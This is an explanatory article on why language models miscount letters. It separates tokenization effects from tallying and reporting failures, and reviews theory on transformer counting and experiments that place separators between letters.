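# Separating access to letters inside tokens from counting skill in language-model counting benchmarks

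## Tokens, hidden letters and what a counting score mixes together

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A counting benchmark for these models is a set of questions whose answers are whole numbers, such as how often a letter occurs in a word, how many words are in a list, or how many times a symbol repeats in a row. Testers like counting questions because a child can answer them, they require no outside knowledge, and one line of code can check the result. The best-known example is how many r's are in "strawberry". ChatGPT was still answering two in the summer of 2024.

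That answer may come from a failure to count, but it could also come from a lack of access to the letters. Language models receive text as tokens, not individual letters, so even a model that counts perfectly could get the question wrong.

### How a tokenizer cuts up text

Before text reaches a model, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into chunks called tokens and replaces each one with a number, the token ID. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. The ID points to an entry in the vocabulary, the fixed list of every token the model can take in or put out. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) explains that each ID also corresponds to an embedding, a long row of numbers that represents the token inside the model. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

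Most tokenizers use pieces of words as a compromise between single characters and whole words. A vocabulary of single characters would be tiny, but it would turn every text into a very long sequence, which takes a lot of computation to process. A vocabulary of whole words would keep sequences short, but it would never be complete because people keep coining words. The usual way to choose the pieces is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. (Today's tokenizers mostly start from bytes, which is equivalent for English letters.) Frequent strings, including some whole words,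 end up as single symbols.

Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer*, work through a toy case, the eleven-character string `aaabdaaabac`:

1. The most frequent pair is `aa`. Writing Z for it gives `ZabdZabac`, nine tokens.
2. Now `ab` is the most frequent pair. Writing Y for it gives `ZYdZYac`, seven tokens.
3. Then `ZY` is. Writing X for it gives `XdXac`, five tokens.

The original string has seven a's. Anyone who sees only `XdXac`, without the list of merges, will find one. Each X replaces three of the other six, but the symbol X doesn't show this.

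The process loses no information. OpenAI's notes on its tokenizer, *tiktoken*, describe BPE as reversible and lossless, and anyone with the merge list can turn X back into `aaab`. But the merge list is part of the tokenizer, and the model receives only the numbers.

### What reaches the model when someone types "strawberry"

According to the blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and passes on the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. The model uses these numbers to look up three rows in its embedding table. It receives the three tokens in order, without the word's ten letters or any sign of how many there are. To arrive at three r's from this input, it must somehow have learned that token 496 stands for a string with one r, token 675 for a string with none and token 15717 for a string with two.

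How a word splits into tokens depends as much on the tokenizer and the context as on the word. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", which puts the first r in the second token instead of the first. A leading space or capital can also change the tokens. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "world" in mid-sentence is token 1917, while "World" at the start of a sentence is token 10343. Tokenizers differ widely on longer words. Roberts, Han and Albanie found that some cut "antidisestablishmentarianism" into four pieces and others into nine. The same benchmark question therefore has different letters hidden in different places, depending on the model answering it.

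Models still learn a good deal about spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald showed this in *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022), and Sato and Sasano have since studied where the knowledge comes from in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026). They trained a small classifier to decide, from a token's embedding alone, whether the token contains a given letter. Token length was held equal between the two classes, and guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 75.5% of the time on the embeddings of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 84.0% on those of the larger GPT-J. Some of the information comes from the tokenizer, whose merge rules make certain pieces more likely to follow others. Some comes from the language, since a token used like a plural noun probably ends in s.

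Models have only partial access to the letters inside a token. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models of roughly seven billion parameters to spell single tokens letter by letter. Meta's Llama 3 8B spelled the entire token correctly 94% of the time and Amber 59%, and accuracy fell toward the later letters. They also found that the embeddings mostly encode the first letter, and that the models reconstruct the rest in later stages of processing. A model can therefore get the letters wrong before it starts counting.

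### Three steps to a letter count

To answer a letter-counting question correctly, a model normally has to complete three steps. It has to recover which characters its tokens contain and, for some tasks, their order (*sub-token access*). It then has to keep a correct running total of the items it identifies (*tallying*) and turn that total into the correct written answer (*reporting*).

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, separate access from tallying most plainly, calling them "token awareness" and "counting ability". They point out that if a model cannot tell how many r's "str" contains, its count for "strawberry" is off from the first token, however well it counts. Reporting deserves its own step because Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found signs of the correct count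 in the internal activity of models that then wrote a different number.

An example from Karpathy and Turgutlu shows how hard it is to tell from a model's answer which step failed. The string ".DefaultCellStyle" is a single token for GPT-4. When asked how many times the letter l occurs in it, the model answered three instead of four. Misreading the token, miscounting or making an error at the final step could each produce a miss by one. But GPT-4 also failed to reverse the string, which involves no counting, and it succeeded once it had first written the characters out with spaces between them. This suggests that the model had trouble accessing the letters inside the token. It is a single example from a lecture, and the reversal is not direct evidence about the count, but it illustrates a sound method, which is to change what one step requires, leave the others alone, and see whether the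 error goes away.

A simple formula makes the problem exact:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{tally}) \times P(\text{report})$$

It assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently of one another and that errors never cancel.

Two models can get the same counting score even when their errors have different causes. On a word of three tokens, suppose a hypothetical Model A recovers the letters of any one token with probability 0.97, tallies correctly with probability 0.95 and always reports its total faithfully. Its expected score is 0.97³ × 0.95 × 1, or about 0.87. A hypothetical Model B with perfect access and reporting, but only a 0.87 probability of tallying correctly, has the same expected score. All of Model B's errors come from tallying, whereas Model A loses more to failures in recovering letters.

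The two models' scores differ on other material. When they count whole words in a list, and the tallying is equally hard, Model A's score rises to 0.95 while Model B's stays at 0.87. On words of six tokens, Model A's score drops to about 0.79, while Model B's stays at 0.87 as long as the extra length does not make its tallying less accurate.

The formula's assumptions do not hold for real models. A long word tends to have both more tokens to unpack and more letters to add up, so access and tallying fail together. Errors can also cancel, as when a model counts no r in "str" and three in "berry" and still answers three. Guessing gets some answers right without any of the steps. Datta and colleagues balanced their 10,000 questions evenly across the answers one, two and three, so a program that always replies "1" scores 33%. Without such balancing the same program could do far better, since most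 letters in most words occur only once (seven of the eight different letters in "strawberry", for instance). The formula helps show what a score mixes together, but it cannot be used to calculate the separate parts from the score.

### When a score supports a claim

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before anyone tested a language model, because they also measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. They call it a problem of *construct validity*. A score supports a claim about an ability only if the test controls for other reasons the subject might succeed or fail.

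For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined articles on 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what its makers said it measured. The paper recommends measuring the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon", because unmeasured subtasks can distort a score. It also recommends testing each subtask separately and adjusting the score, so that a model does not lose marks for reasoning when it only lacked a fact. For letter counting, that means first testing whether the model can spell the word.

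A model can also answer correctly because it has memorized a famous answer, which shows neither access to letters nor counting skill. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 leading chatbots answered the plain "strawberry" question correctly but still made mistakes on small variations. Google's Gemini, for example, failed when the question contained a misspelling with an extra r and a distracting parenthesis.

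*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) develops the statistical side of construct validity. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If letter counting measures counting, models' scores on it should correlate more strongly with their scores on counting words in a list than with their spelling scores. The check is weak when applied across models of very different strength, since a strong model tends to be better at everything.

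### Six families of counting task

Benchmarks described as counting tests make different demands on models. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) tests a range of models on how often a letter occurs, how long a word is and how many distinct letters it has. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) adds questions about a letter's position. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) uses long runs of one repeated item. These tasks and counting list entries all require the model to report an answer, but they differ in their other demands.

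| Task | Example | Sub-token access | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of a letter | r in "strawberry": 3 | How many of that letter each token holds | Add across tokens |
| Word length | Letters in "strawberry": 10 | How many characters each token holds | Add across tokens |
| Distinct letters | Different letters in "strawberry": 8 | Every letter of every token | Add, leaving out repeats |
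| Letter position | Last n in "cinnamon", counting from 0: 7 | Letters and their order | Count the characters that come before |
| List length | Words in a list | None | One per entry |
| Repeated identical items | a, a, a, a, … | None, if each item is its own token | One per item |

Word length is the least demanding of the four letter tasks, because a model needs to know only how many letters each token has. "Str" has three, "aw" has two and "berry" has five. The distinct-letters task also requires knowing which letters each token contains. The three tokens have three, two and four different letters, which add up to nine, but the right answer is eight because "str" and "berry" share an r. A model that knew only the count for each token would get this wrong every time. Position is the only task in which the order of letters inside a token matters, so a model can fail it even if it knows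 every letter in each token.

The last two families use *visible items*, which a model can identify without recovering characters inside a token. A word in a list is a visible item even when the tokenizer splits it into several pieces, as long as the model can tell where one entry ends and another begins. Some list tasks mix the target words with distractors, so the model must also pick out the right entries. Dai and Fan avoid this by making every item the same. In their task, each item adds one to the total and no item records the total. Because the items are indistinguishable, a note the model writes halfway through cannot be matched to the place it refers to. They measure a model's *counting capacity*, the longest sequence for which it still returns the exact count more often than not. Counting capacity is a length, so it is not directly comparable with a percentage from a letter-counting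 test.

A model can access identical items individually only if the format helps separate them. Zhang and colleagues note that tokenizers commonly pack two to four consecutive letters into one token, so an unbroken run of a's brings back the access problem. Dai and Fan separate the items with a *delimiter*, such as a comma.

Reporting also varies, even within one family. Datta and colleagues took the single most probable next token as the model's answer, which leaves no room for a *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning a model may write before answering. Fu and colleagues required a table of every letter in the word in a strict computer-readable format, and marked the whole word wrong if any entry was wrong. Under that rule, a hypothetical model that counted each letter correctly 98% of the time would pass on a word with eight different letters only about 85% of the time. The worked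 example in their prompt, as printed, also omits the t from "strawberry", which probably did not help the models produce complete tables. Two letter-counting scores may differ because of details like these alone.

### Controls

The simplest control is to test access to letters without requiring a count. A tester can ask the model to spell a word out or, as in one of Xu and Ma's tasks, to answer yes or no to whether "raw" is part of "strawberry". A tester can also make the letters visible and keep the counting task the same. Zhang and colleagues do this by inserting delimiters between the letters. Xu and Ma leave the text unchanged but override its *canonical tokenization*, the split the tokenizer would normally produce, so that each letter of the word becomes its own token. Uzan and Pinter observe that published studies contradict each other on how much tokenization is to blame for counting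 errors.

Changing what the model learned from takes more resources. One way is to train a *byte-level model*, which reads one byte at a time and so receives each English letter separately. A large set of ordinary questions takes fewer resources and can help separate the two causes without any intervention. Errors should vary with how words split into tokens if hidden letters cause them, and with the size of the count if tallying does.

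Measuring counting skill alone requires tasks that don't depend on access to letters inside tokens. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) pairs character tasks with equivalent tasks on whole words, to separate understanding the instruction from knowing what is inside a token. A stricter version for counting is a *matched design*, in which the letter task and the word task have the same length, true count and answer format, and differ only in whether the items are hidden inside tokens. Swapping one visible symbol for another then tests whether a model can count in general or only counts certain strings well.

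All of these controls use the model's written answers, so none of them isolates reporting. To isolate it, researchers train a simple predictor, called a *probe*, to estimate the count from the model's internal activations, and compare that estimate with the written answer.

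## What theory says about counting items the model can see

Making letters visible to a language model helps only if the model can count them. If it cannot count items even when each is its own token, hidden letters do not fully explain a wrong letter count for "strawberry". Theorists have studied both whether transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can count in principle and whether they learn to.

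### How attention counts

A transformer holds one vector (a row of numbers) for each token and updates all the vectors together in a fixed number of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, *attention*, computes a weighted average for each position from the vectors at other positions, with weights that add up to one. A layer has several attention *heads*, which each compute their own average in parallel. The second part, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each position's vector separately.

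An average can be used for counting. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over n positions and picks up a 1 from each item that matches the target and a 0 from every other item. If k items match, the head returns

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j = \frac{k}{n}$$

where $x_j$ is the 1 or 0 at position j. This is a fraction, and the model still has to recover k from it.

Averaging gives 0.3 for three matches among ten items and for 30 among 100, so later layers cannot distinguish the two cases from this number alone. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that a transformer with no information about order gives "10" and "1100" the same representation. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* by writing a sequence twice, which doubles the count but leaves every average unchanged.

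The model can recover k from k/n if it also finds n. It can do this using any token that occurs exactly once, such as a marker at the start of the text. A second head that attends evenly but picks up a 1 only from the marker returns 1/n. Dividing k/n by 1/n gives k, so the short sequence gives 0.3/0.1 = 3 and the long one gives 0.3/0.01 = 30. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) proposes that transformers count this way, building k/n and 1/n and then learning to get k from the pair.

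The division gets harder as the list gets longer. One more match raises the fraction from 0.3 to 0.4 among ten items, but only from 0.30 to 0.31 among 100, so the error in the fraction must stay below 0.05 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. Errors in 1/n also matter more in longer lists. An estimate of 1/n that is 2% too low turns a count of 3 into 3.06, which still rounds to 3, but it turns 30 into 30.6, which rounds to 31. Distinguishing every possible count takes about four binary digits for ten items and seven for 100. Real models compute with 16- or 32-bit numbers, which have enough digits for a list of 100, but training must also find weights accurate enough to use that precision.

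### When the vocabulary outgrows the embedding

Yehudai and colleagues study the task of counting how many times the last token of a sequence appears in that sequence. They ask how the task's difficulty depends on the sequence length n, the vocabulary size m and the embedding dimension d, which is the number of values in each token's vector.

If the embedding dimension d is at least the vocabulary size m, every token can have its own coordinate. With a vocabulary of four letters, a could be (1, 0, 0, 0) and b could be (0, 1, 0, 0). Adding up the vectors for "a a b a" gives (3, 1, 0, 0), a histogram of the sequence. One attention layer can produce this histogram divided by the sequence length n, and an MLP can read off the relevant entry.

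If m is larger than d, there are too few coordinates for each token to have its own. Some vectors must overlap, so each occurrence of one token disturbs the reading for another. Yehudai and colleagues prove that once m reaches 2d, the histogram method has an error of at least order √n on some inputs. For example, if d = 50, m = 100 and a sequence contains 50 copies each of the two tokens that overlap most, the reading for either token will be off by about five.

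Another method tolerates overlap. The head attends only to the k copies of the token being counted, so each gets a weight of 1/k, and the MLP turns 1/k into k. Neighbouring values of 1/k get closer as k grows, from a gap of 0.083 between 1/3 and 1/4 to about 0.001 between 1/30 and 1/31. The paper proves that a standard MLP needs a number of units proportional to n to keep all the counts separate.

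Large language models have embeddings of a few thousand numbers, far fewer than the tokens in their vocabularies, so their token vectors do overlap. The paper concludes that exact counting becomes "virtually unlearnable" in this situation, which is stronger than its mathematics supports for models of that size. Its general result for deep transformers says that, on some sequence of about N items, the error is at least

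$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{C}{m^{1/d}-1}$$

where C grows with the size of the weights and the number of heads and layers. For m = 100,000 and d = 4,000, the denominator is about 0.003. Even if C were only 1, the bound would be negative, and so rule nothing out, for sequences of fewer than about 700 items. A row of a's and b's also contains only two tokens to keep apart, however large the full vocabulary is.

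The bottleneck does show up in small models. When Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers with embeddings of 16, 32 or 64 numbers, errors rose with vocabulary size until the models did no better than always guessing the average count. Models with larger embeddings handled larger vocabularies before their accuracy fell.

The same researchers also tested four pretrained models of two to four billion parameters, asking how often a number occurred in an array of 5 to 30 numbers and requiring an immediate answer. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B got much worse as the arrays grew. Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini did far better, though they declined too. Crowded embeddings are a less likely explanation here because the arrays contained at most eight different numbers. The prompt also stated the array's length, so the models did not have to work out n. All four models are transformers, and the paper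 attributes the difference between them to Qwen's training on code and mathematics and Phi's on synthetic logic data. Each combination of length and vocabulary had only ten arrays, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single score.

### Small transformers trained to count

Chang and Bisk removed most of the other obstacles to counting. They trained transformers of one, two and four layers from scratch on counting alone, made every item and every number a single token, and used 1,024-dimensional embeddings, far larger than the vocabulary required. The model had to give the running count at each position, so the right output for "a a a" was "1 2 3". They trained the models on counts up to 50 and tested them on counts up to 100.

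They compared five treatments of *position encoding*, the information a transformer receives about where each token stands. In the basic task, three gave perfect accuracy up to 50, and all five gave zero accuracy above 50. Teaching the models to recite the numbers up to 100 made no difference.

The researchers then let sequences start from a later number, so that one opening with 20 continues 21, 22, 23. The models could now practice every number up to 100 without ever seeing more than 50 items. In a separate task, they mixed ten different symbols and asked for a running count of each. No symbol occurred more than ten times, but the test sequences were longer than any in training. These are the accuracies of the four-layer models, in percent:

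| Position encoding | Shifted start, up to 50 items | Shifted start, 51–100 items | Ten symbols, longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 46.1 | 100 |
| Sinusoidal | 100 | 48.6 | 100 |
| Learned absolute | 100 | 51.9 | 100 |
| Rotary | 100 | 98.9 | 52.5 |
| Scalar | 100 | 83.8 | 98.2 |

Each figure is the best result from five training runs, so a typical run may do worse. Rotary encoding, which many current language models use, also failed when Chang and Bisk made the test sequences four times as long as the training sequences, although it looks like an exception in the third column.

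The last column suggests that large counts are a bigger problem than long text. Most of the models handled longer text as long as each count stayed within the range they were trained on, but they had more trouble with counts above that range. A model that has learned small counts should therefore be able to count the letters in "strawberry" if it can see them, but it may have trouble with a row of several hundred a's.

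Older recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and carry a state forward, did much better than transformers. A single layer was enough for perfect accuracy beyond the trained range, although the simplest kind fell slightly short with mixed symbols. Transformers have no such state to increase by one with each item.

### Constant depth does not rule out counting

Some researchers go further and argue that transformers cannot count internally at all. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reason that a fixed number of layers confines transformers to a class of problems called TC⁰, whereas counting takes more steps as the input grows. (They grant that transformers with hand-set weights can count, but don't regard this as genuine step-by-step counting.)

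TC⁰ is the class of problems that networks of simple logical gates, called circuits, can solve with constant depth and a size that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Each gate may take any number of inputs, and the circuits may use *threshold gates*, which test whether at least, or at most, k of their inputs are 1. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve only problems in TC⁰.

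But circuits of threshold gates can count. To test whether exactly three of ten items match, a circuit needs one gate for "at least three", one for "at most three" and an AND gate to combine them. Repeating these three gates for every possible answer from 0 to 10 takes 33 gates and gives the exact count. For 100 items it takes 303 gates, but the depth is still two. Adding up all the items at once takes no more steps for a longer list, unlike counting them one by one, and attention also combines all its inputs at once.

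TC⁰ is only an upper limit on what transformers can compute, so membership in the class does not prove that a transformer can solve a problem. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that transformers, including those with logarithmic precision, can express any property that combines polynomial inequalities between token counts. "Exactly three a's" and "more a's than b's" are among the simplest cases.

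The smaller class AC⁰ does exclude counting. Its circuits have no threshold gates and cannot decide whether most of their inputs are 1. According to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, transformers fall into AC⁰ if their precision stays constant however long the input becomes. Real models have constant precision, but these theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they do not rule out a model counting ten letters or 100 list entries.

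Learning is a bigger obstacle. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. All the tasks lie in TC⁰, but the models generalized to longer inputs on only some of them. Success depended on whether a program in C-RASP, a very simple programming language, could solve the task. C-RASP programs can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, and add, subtract and compare the counts. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the framework the most predictive one known.

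C-RASP can express majority (are there more a's than b's?) but not parity (is the number of a's even?), and transformers learn majority far more readily. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) attributes the difficulty of parity to its changing whenever any one symbol changes. Weights that compute such a function on long inputs must be tuned so finely that training rarely finds them. An exact count also changes with every matching item, while a majority changes only near a tie. In addition, a model can decide a majority by comparing two internal quantities without outputting either one. This may be why transformers can compare counts in sequences longer than those in training, while Chang and Bisk's models could not report counts at such lengths.

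Precision also affects what training can guarantee. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that if a transformer rounds its numbers inside attention, training up to some finite, computable length can ensure correct answers on all longer inputs. That length may be exponential in the size of the model. Without this rounding, there is no such general guarantee, even for two-layer transformers.

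### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought lets the model write down its running total. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the number of steps can grow with the list. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer can simulate a machine that updates a counter with each symbol it reads if the number of written steps is proportional to the input length. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length, they add little power.

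Counting already lies within TC⁰, so it does not require a chain of thought. A chain of thought does make counting easier to learn, because at each step the model only has to add one or zero to the total it has just written. Parity benefits in the same way. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* notes that the weights need much less fine tuning once the model can write out its steps.

Counting in writing can still fail on longer lists. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to work out parity in writing, and the models failed on inputs longer than those in training. One general obstacle is finding the right place in the input at each step. Performance improved when the researchers added *signposts*, unique labels that mark each place. The words in a list without repeats might serve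 as signposts, but a row of identical a's has none.

Yehudai and colleagues saw a small model, Gemma 2 2B, lose track of its position in this way while counting the 2s in an array of 20 numbers. The array contained six 2s, but the model wrote an extra 2 into its working and answered seven. On longer arrays, it often wrote a short Python program instead of counting item by item, then made up the program's output.

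## Putting separators between the letters

Putting separators between the letters as a control comes from Zhang and colleagues, who in 2024 combined it with either allowing or forbidding the model to write out its working. Separators make the individual letters visible, and written working makes them easier to tally. Both changes are to the prompt, so the method also works on commercial models whose tokenizers are secret.

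### One string in four formats

A script generated random strings of a's and b's, 1,000 in each of three length ranges (10–20, 20–30 and 30–40 letters), and wrote each string in four formats. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to count the a's and, separately, the b's without running code. Because the strings were random, the models could not rely on memorized answers or on knowing how a word is spelled.

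GPT-4o's tokenizer treats the four formats roughly as follows:

| Format | Example | Tokens | Tokens for 35 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | `abaab` | Two to four letters each | 9–18 |
| Spaces | `a b a a b` | One letter, merged with the space before it | 35 |
| Commas | `a, b, a, a, b` | One letter with its space, then a comma | 70 |
| Quoted | `"a", "b", "a", "a", "b"` | One letter alone, then punctuation | 105 |

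All three separated formats give each letter its own token. Only the quoted format also frees the letter from the space.

The researchers used three prompts. The first asked for the number straight away. The second told the model to think step by step but didn't specify the steps. The third, which they call *supervised chain of thought*, told the model to go through the string, keep a counter and write out the process. These are GPT-4o mini's scores for counting a's, in percent. "Working" means the third prompt.

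| Format | 10–20, direct | 10–20, working | 20–30, direct | 20–30, working | 30–40, direct | 30–40, working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.1 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 16.1 | 24.9 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 19.4 | 38.6 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quoted | 50.7 | 96.8 | 15.8 | 81.6 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

### When visible letters help

On strings of 30–40 letters, neither quoting the letters nor using written working helps by itself. Quoting the letters raises the accuracy of direct answers from 6.4% to 7.9%, a difference small enough to be chance, and the researchers put pure guessing at 3–4%. Written working on plain strings lowers accuracy to 2.0%. Combining the two methods raises it to 56.1%.

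Making letters visible can raise a model's score only as far as its ability to tally them allows. If GPT-4o mini can tally 35 visible letters without written steps only about 8% of the time, perfect access to the letters cannot raise its score above about 8%. On short strings, it tallies correctly without written steps about half the time, and separating the letters with commas raises the accuracy of its direct answers from 30.1% to 56.0%.

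More surprisingly, asking for working lowers accuracy on the longer plain strings. This is probably because the model then needs to know more about the letters inside each token. To answer directly, it needs only the number of a's in each token, and Boman points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (2026) that it could in principle store those numbers for its whole finite vocabulary. When a prompt requires it to go through the string letter by letter, it needs every letter of every token, in order.

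In one of GPT-4o mini's printed answers, the error came from copying the string. The plain string had 20 letters, six of them a's. The model's numbered list of characters stopped at 18 and had only two a's where the string had three in a row. The model then reported five a's, the correct count for its list. Given the looser prompt and a nearly identical string, it listed all six a's but still reported five, so that error came from counting.

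The model's tallying becomes less reliable per letter as strings get longer, even when every letter is visible. A score of 96.8% on quoted strings of about 15 letters corresponds to roughly one error in 460 letters, if errors are independent. At that rate the model would get about 93% of 35-letter strings right, but it got 56.1%.

The wording of the prompt also matters. With the looser prompt, accuracy on the longest quoted strings was 34.9% instead of 56.1%. On strings with spaces, the two prompts gave much closer results, at 8.4% and 10.9%. Part of the apparent effect of tokenization therefore depends on whether the prompt tells the model how to count.

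### Commas, undercounts and rare letters

A follow-up, *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), adds Qwen Turbo, a model from Alibaba. These are the three models' scores for a's in strings of 30–40 letters, all with supervised working:

| Format | GPT-4o mini | Qwen Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0 | 16.2 | 50.6 |
| Spaces | 10.9 | 31.1 | 76.1 |
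| Commas | 28.1 | 59.2 | 91.4 |
| Quoted | 56.1 | 68.1 | 87.3 |

Every model does better with separators, but Claude does best with commas. Quotation marks make the letters at least as visible, so Claude's score, which is four points lower with them, must fall because of a later step, either tallying or reporting. The researchers suspect that the length of Claude's working is the cause. When the letters were quoted, Claude also wrote down each letter's index in the list, unprompted.

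It is unclear from the table how much of the gain comes from access to letters. Adding spaces to plain strings stops the tokenizer from packing several letters together, but this accounts for only 8.9 points of GPT-4o mini's 54.1-point gain and 14.9 of Qwen Turbo's 51.9. Claude is the exception, with 25.5 of its 40.8 points coming from the spaces. The rest of each gain comes from replacing the spaces with another separator. Zhang and colleagues argue that a letter merged with a space still requires some "token awareness", because the model has to know that the merged token contains an "a". But a space followed by "a" is one of the most common tokens in English, and a model that can write working of this kind probably knows which letter the token contains.

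GPT-4o mini's errors on the longest plain strings were all undercounts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tokens such as "abaa", in which the model may fail to notice any a's. Some overcounts appeared once the letters had separators, and with quoted letters most wrong answers were one to three too low. Undercounting is weak evidence that tokens hide letters, since a model that skips letters or stops early will also undercount, and the follow-up found that Claude leans toward overcounting by comparison. The size of the errors is more informative, because the very large errors disappear when the letters become visible, while the small ones, which look like slips in tallying, remain.

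Rare letters were easier to count than common ones, even when each letter was its own token. On quoted strings of 30–40 letters, GPT-4o mini counted b's correctly 70.8% of the time and a's 56.1%. On quoted strings of 80–100 letters drawn from z, b, r and e, the scores were 61.6% for z, 60.2% for b, 54.1% for r and 51.9% for e, with letters that are rarer in English scoring higher. The researchers suspect that common letters carry more associations from training (a is also a word), which distract the model's attention.

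The gap does not come from hidden letters, because every letter is visible in this format. It must come from picking out the target or from keeping the total. Removing the access problem therefore does not isolate a counting process that treats all symbols alike.

The results for longer strings also fit Chang and Bisk's finding that large counts are harder for small transformers than long texts are. A 90-letter string made from four different letters contains about 22 of each, not many more than the 17 or 18 a's in a 35-letter string made from two. Accuracy was about the same for both, although the first string was more than twice as long.

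### Sorting, reversing and a reasoning model

If separators help because they reveal letters, they should also help with tasks that involve letters but no counting. The follow-up tested this on GPT-4o mini by giving it the same characters either as a plain string or as a list.

With separators between the letters, accuracy at reversing random strings of 5–10 letters rose from 46.0% to 70.0% when the model used ordinary step-by-step working. For strings of 25–30 letters, with explicit instructions for each step, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 23.8%. Reversing a string needs no running total, so better tallying cannot explain these gains. But they do not prove that access to the letters is solely responsible, because a list of separate letters also makes it easier for the model to keep its place.

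The results for sorting were more mixed. For 5–10 digits, the list format raised accuracy from 56.2% to 84.4%, but for 5–10 letters only from 24.6% to 32.0%. Sorting letters also requires alphabetical order and, in this task, a rule that capitals come before small letters, and separators don't help with either. On inputs of 15–20 characters, accuracy was close to zero in both formats.

The follow-up also gave plain strings of 30–40 letters to o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, and it got 50% right. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the 70.8% that the much smaller GPT-4o mini got when counting b's in strings with quoted letters, and conclude that more reasoning does not make up for a poor tokenizer. The comparison is uneven because they did not test o1 on quoted strings. On plain strings, GPT-4o mini got only 2–3% right, so o1's training evidently made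 up for much of the problem, though not all of it.

### What else a separator changes

Boman defines a system as *sensitive* to an intervention if the intervention changes its expected error:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\text{error before}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{error after}]$$

For GPT-4o mini on the longest strings, Δ is 98.0 − 43.9 = 54.1 points. A positive Δ shows that adding separators reduces error, but not that better access to the letters is the cause, because separators also change at least four other things.

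Separators lengthen the input. A quoted string has about six to twelve times as many tokens as a plain one. *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested how delimiters affect looking up a value in a list of 40 pairs. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, accuracy tended to be lower with delimiters that produced more tokens, though not in every case. The extra length probably hurts accuracy in the separated formats. If so, it cannot explain their advantage, but it may explain why Claude did better with commas.

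Separators also affect which token represents the letter. An "a" with a space before it is a different token from an "a" without one. Zhang and colleagues think attention can compare a letter with the target more easily when the letter stands alone. That would make the quoted format better for recognizing a letter, which is different from recovering letters inside a longer token.

Some separators are more familiar to models than others. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that scores on general benchmarks depend on the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, and lists how often various delimiters occur in a set of training data. Quoted letters in square brackets look like a Python list, and models were trained on a great deal of Python. Dai and Fan found that one recent model could count up to 89 a's separated by commas, but only up to 19 separated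 by section signs (§).

Finally, a list suggests handling its elements one at a time. In the printed examples, GPT-4o mini's responses referred to "the first element" of a quoted string and "Character 1" of a plain one. A format that prompts the model to go through the items singly supports tallying, which the experiment was supposed to hold constant.

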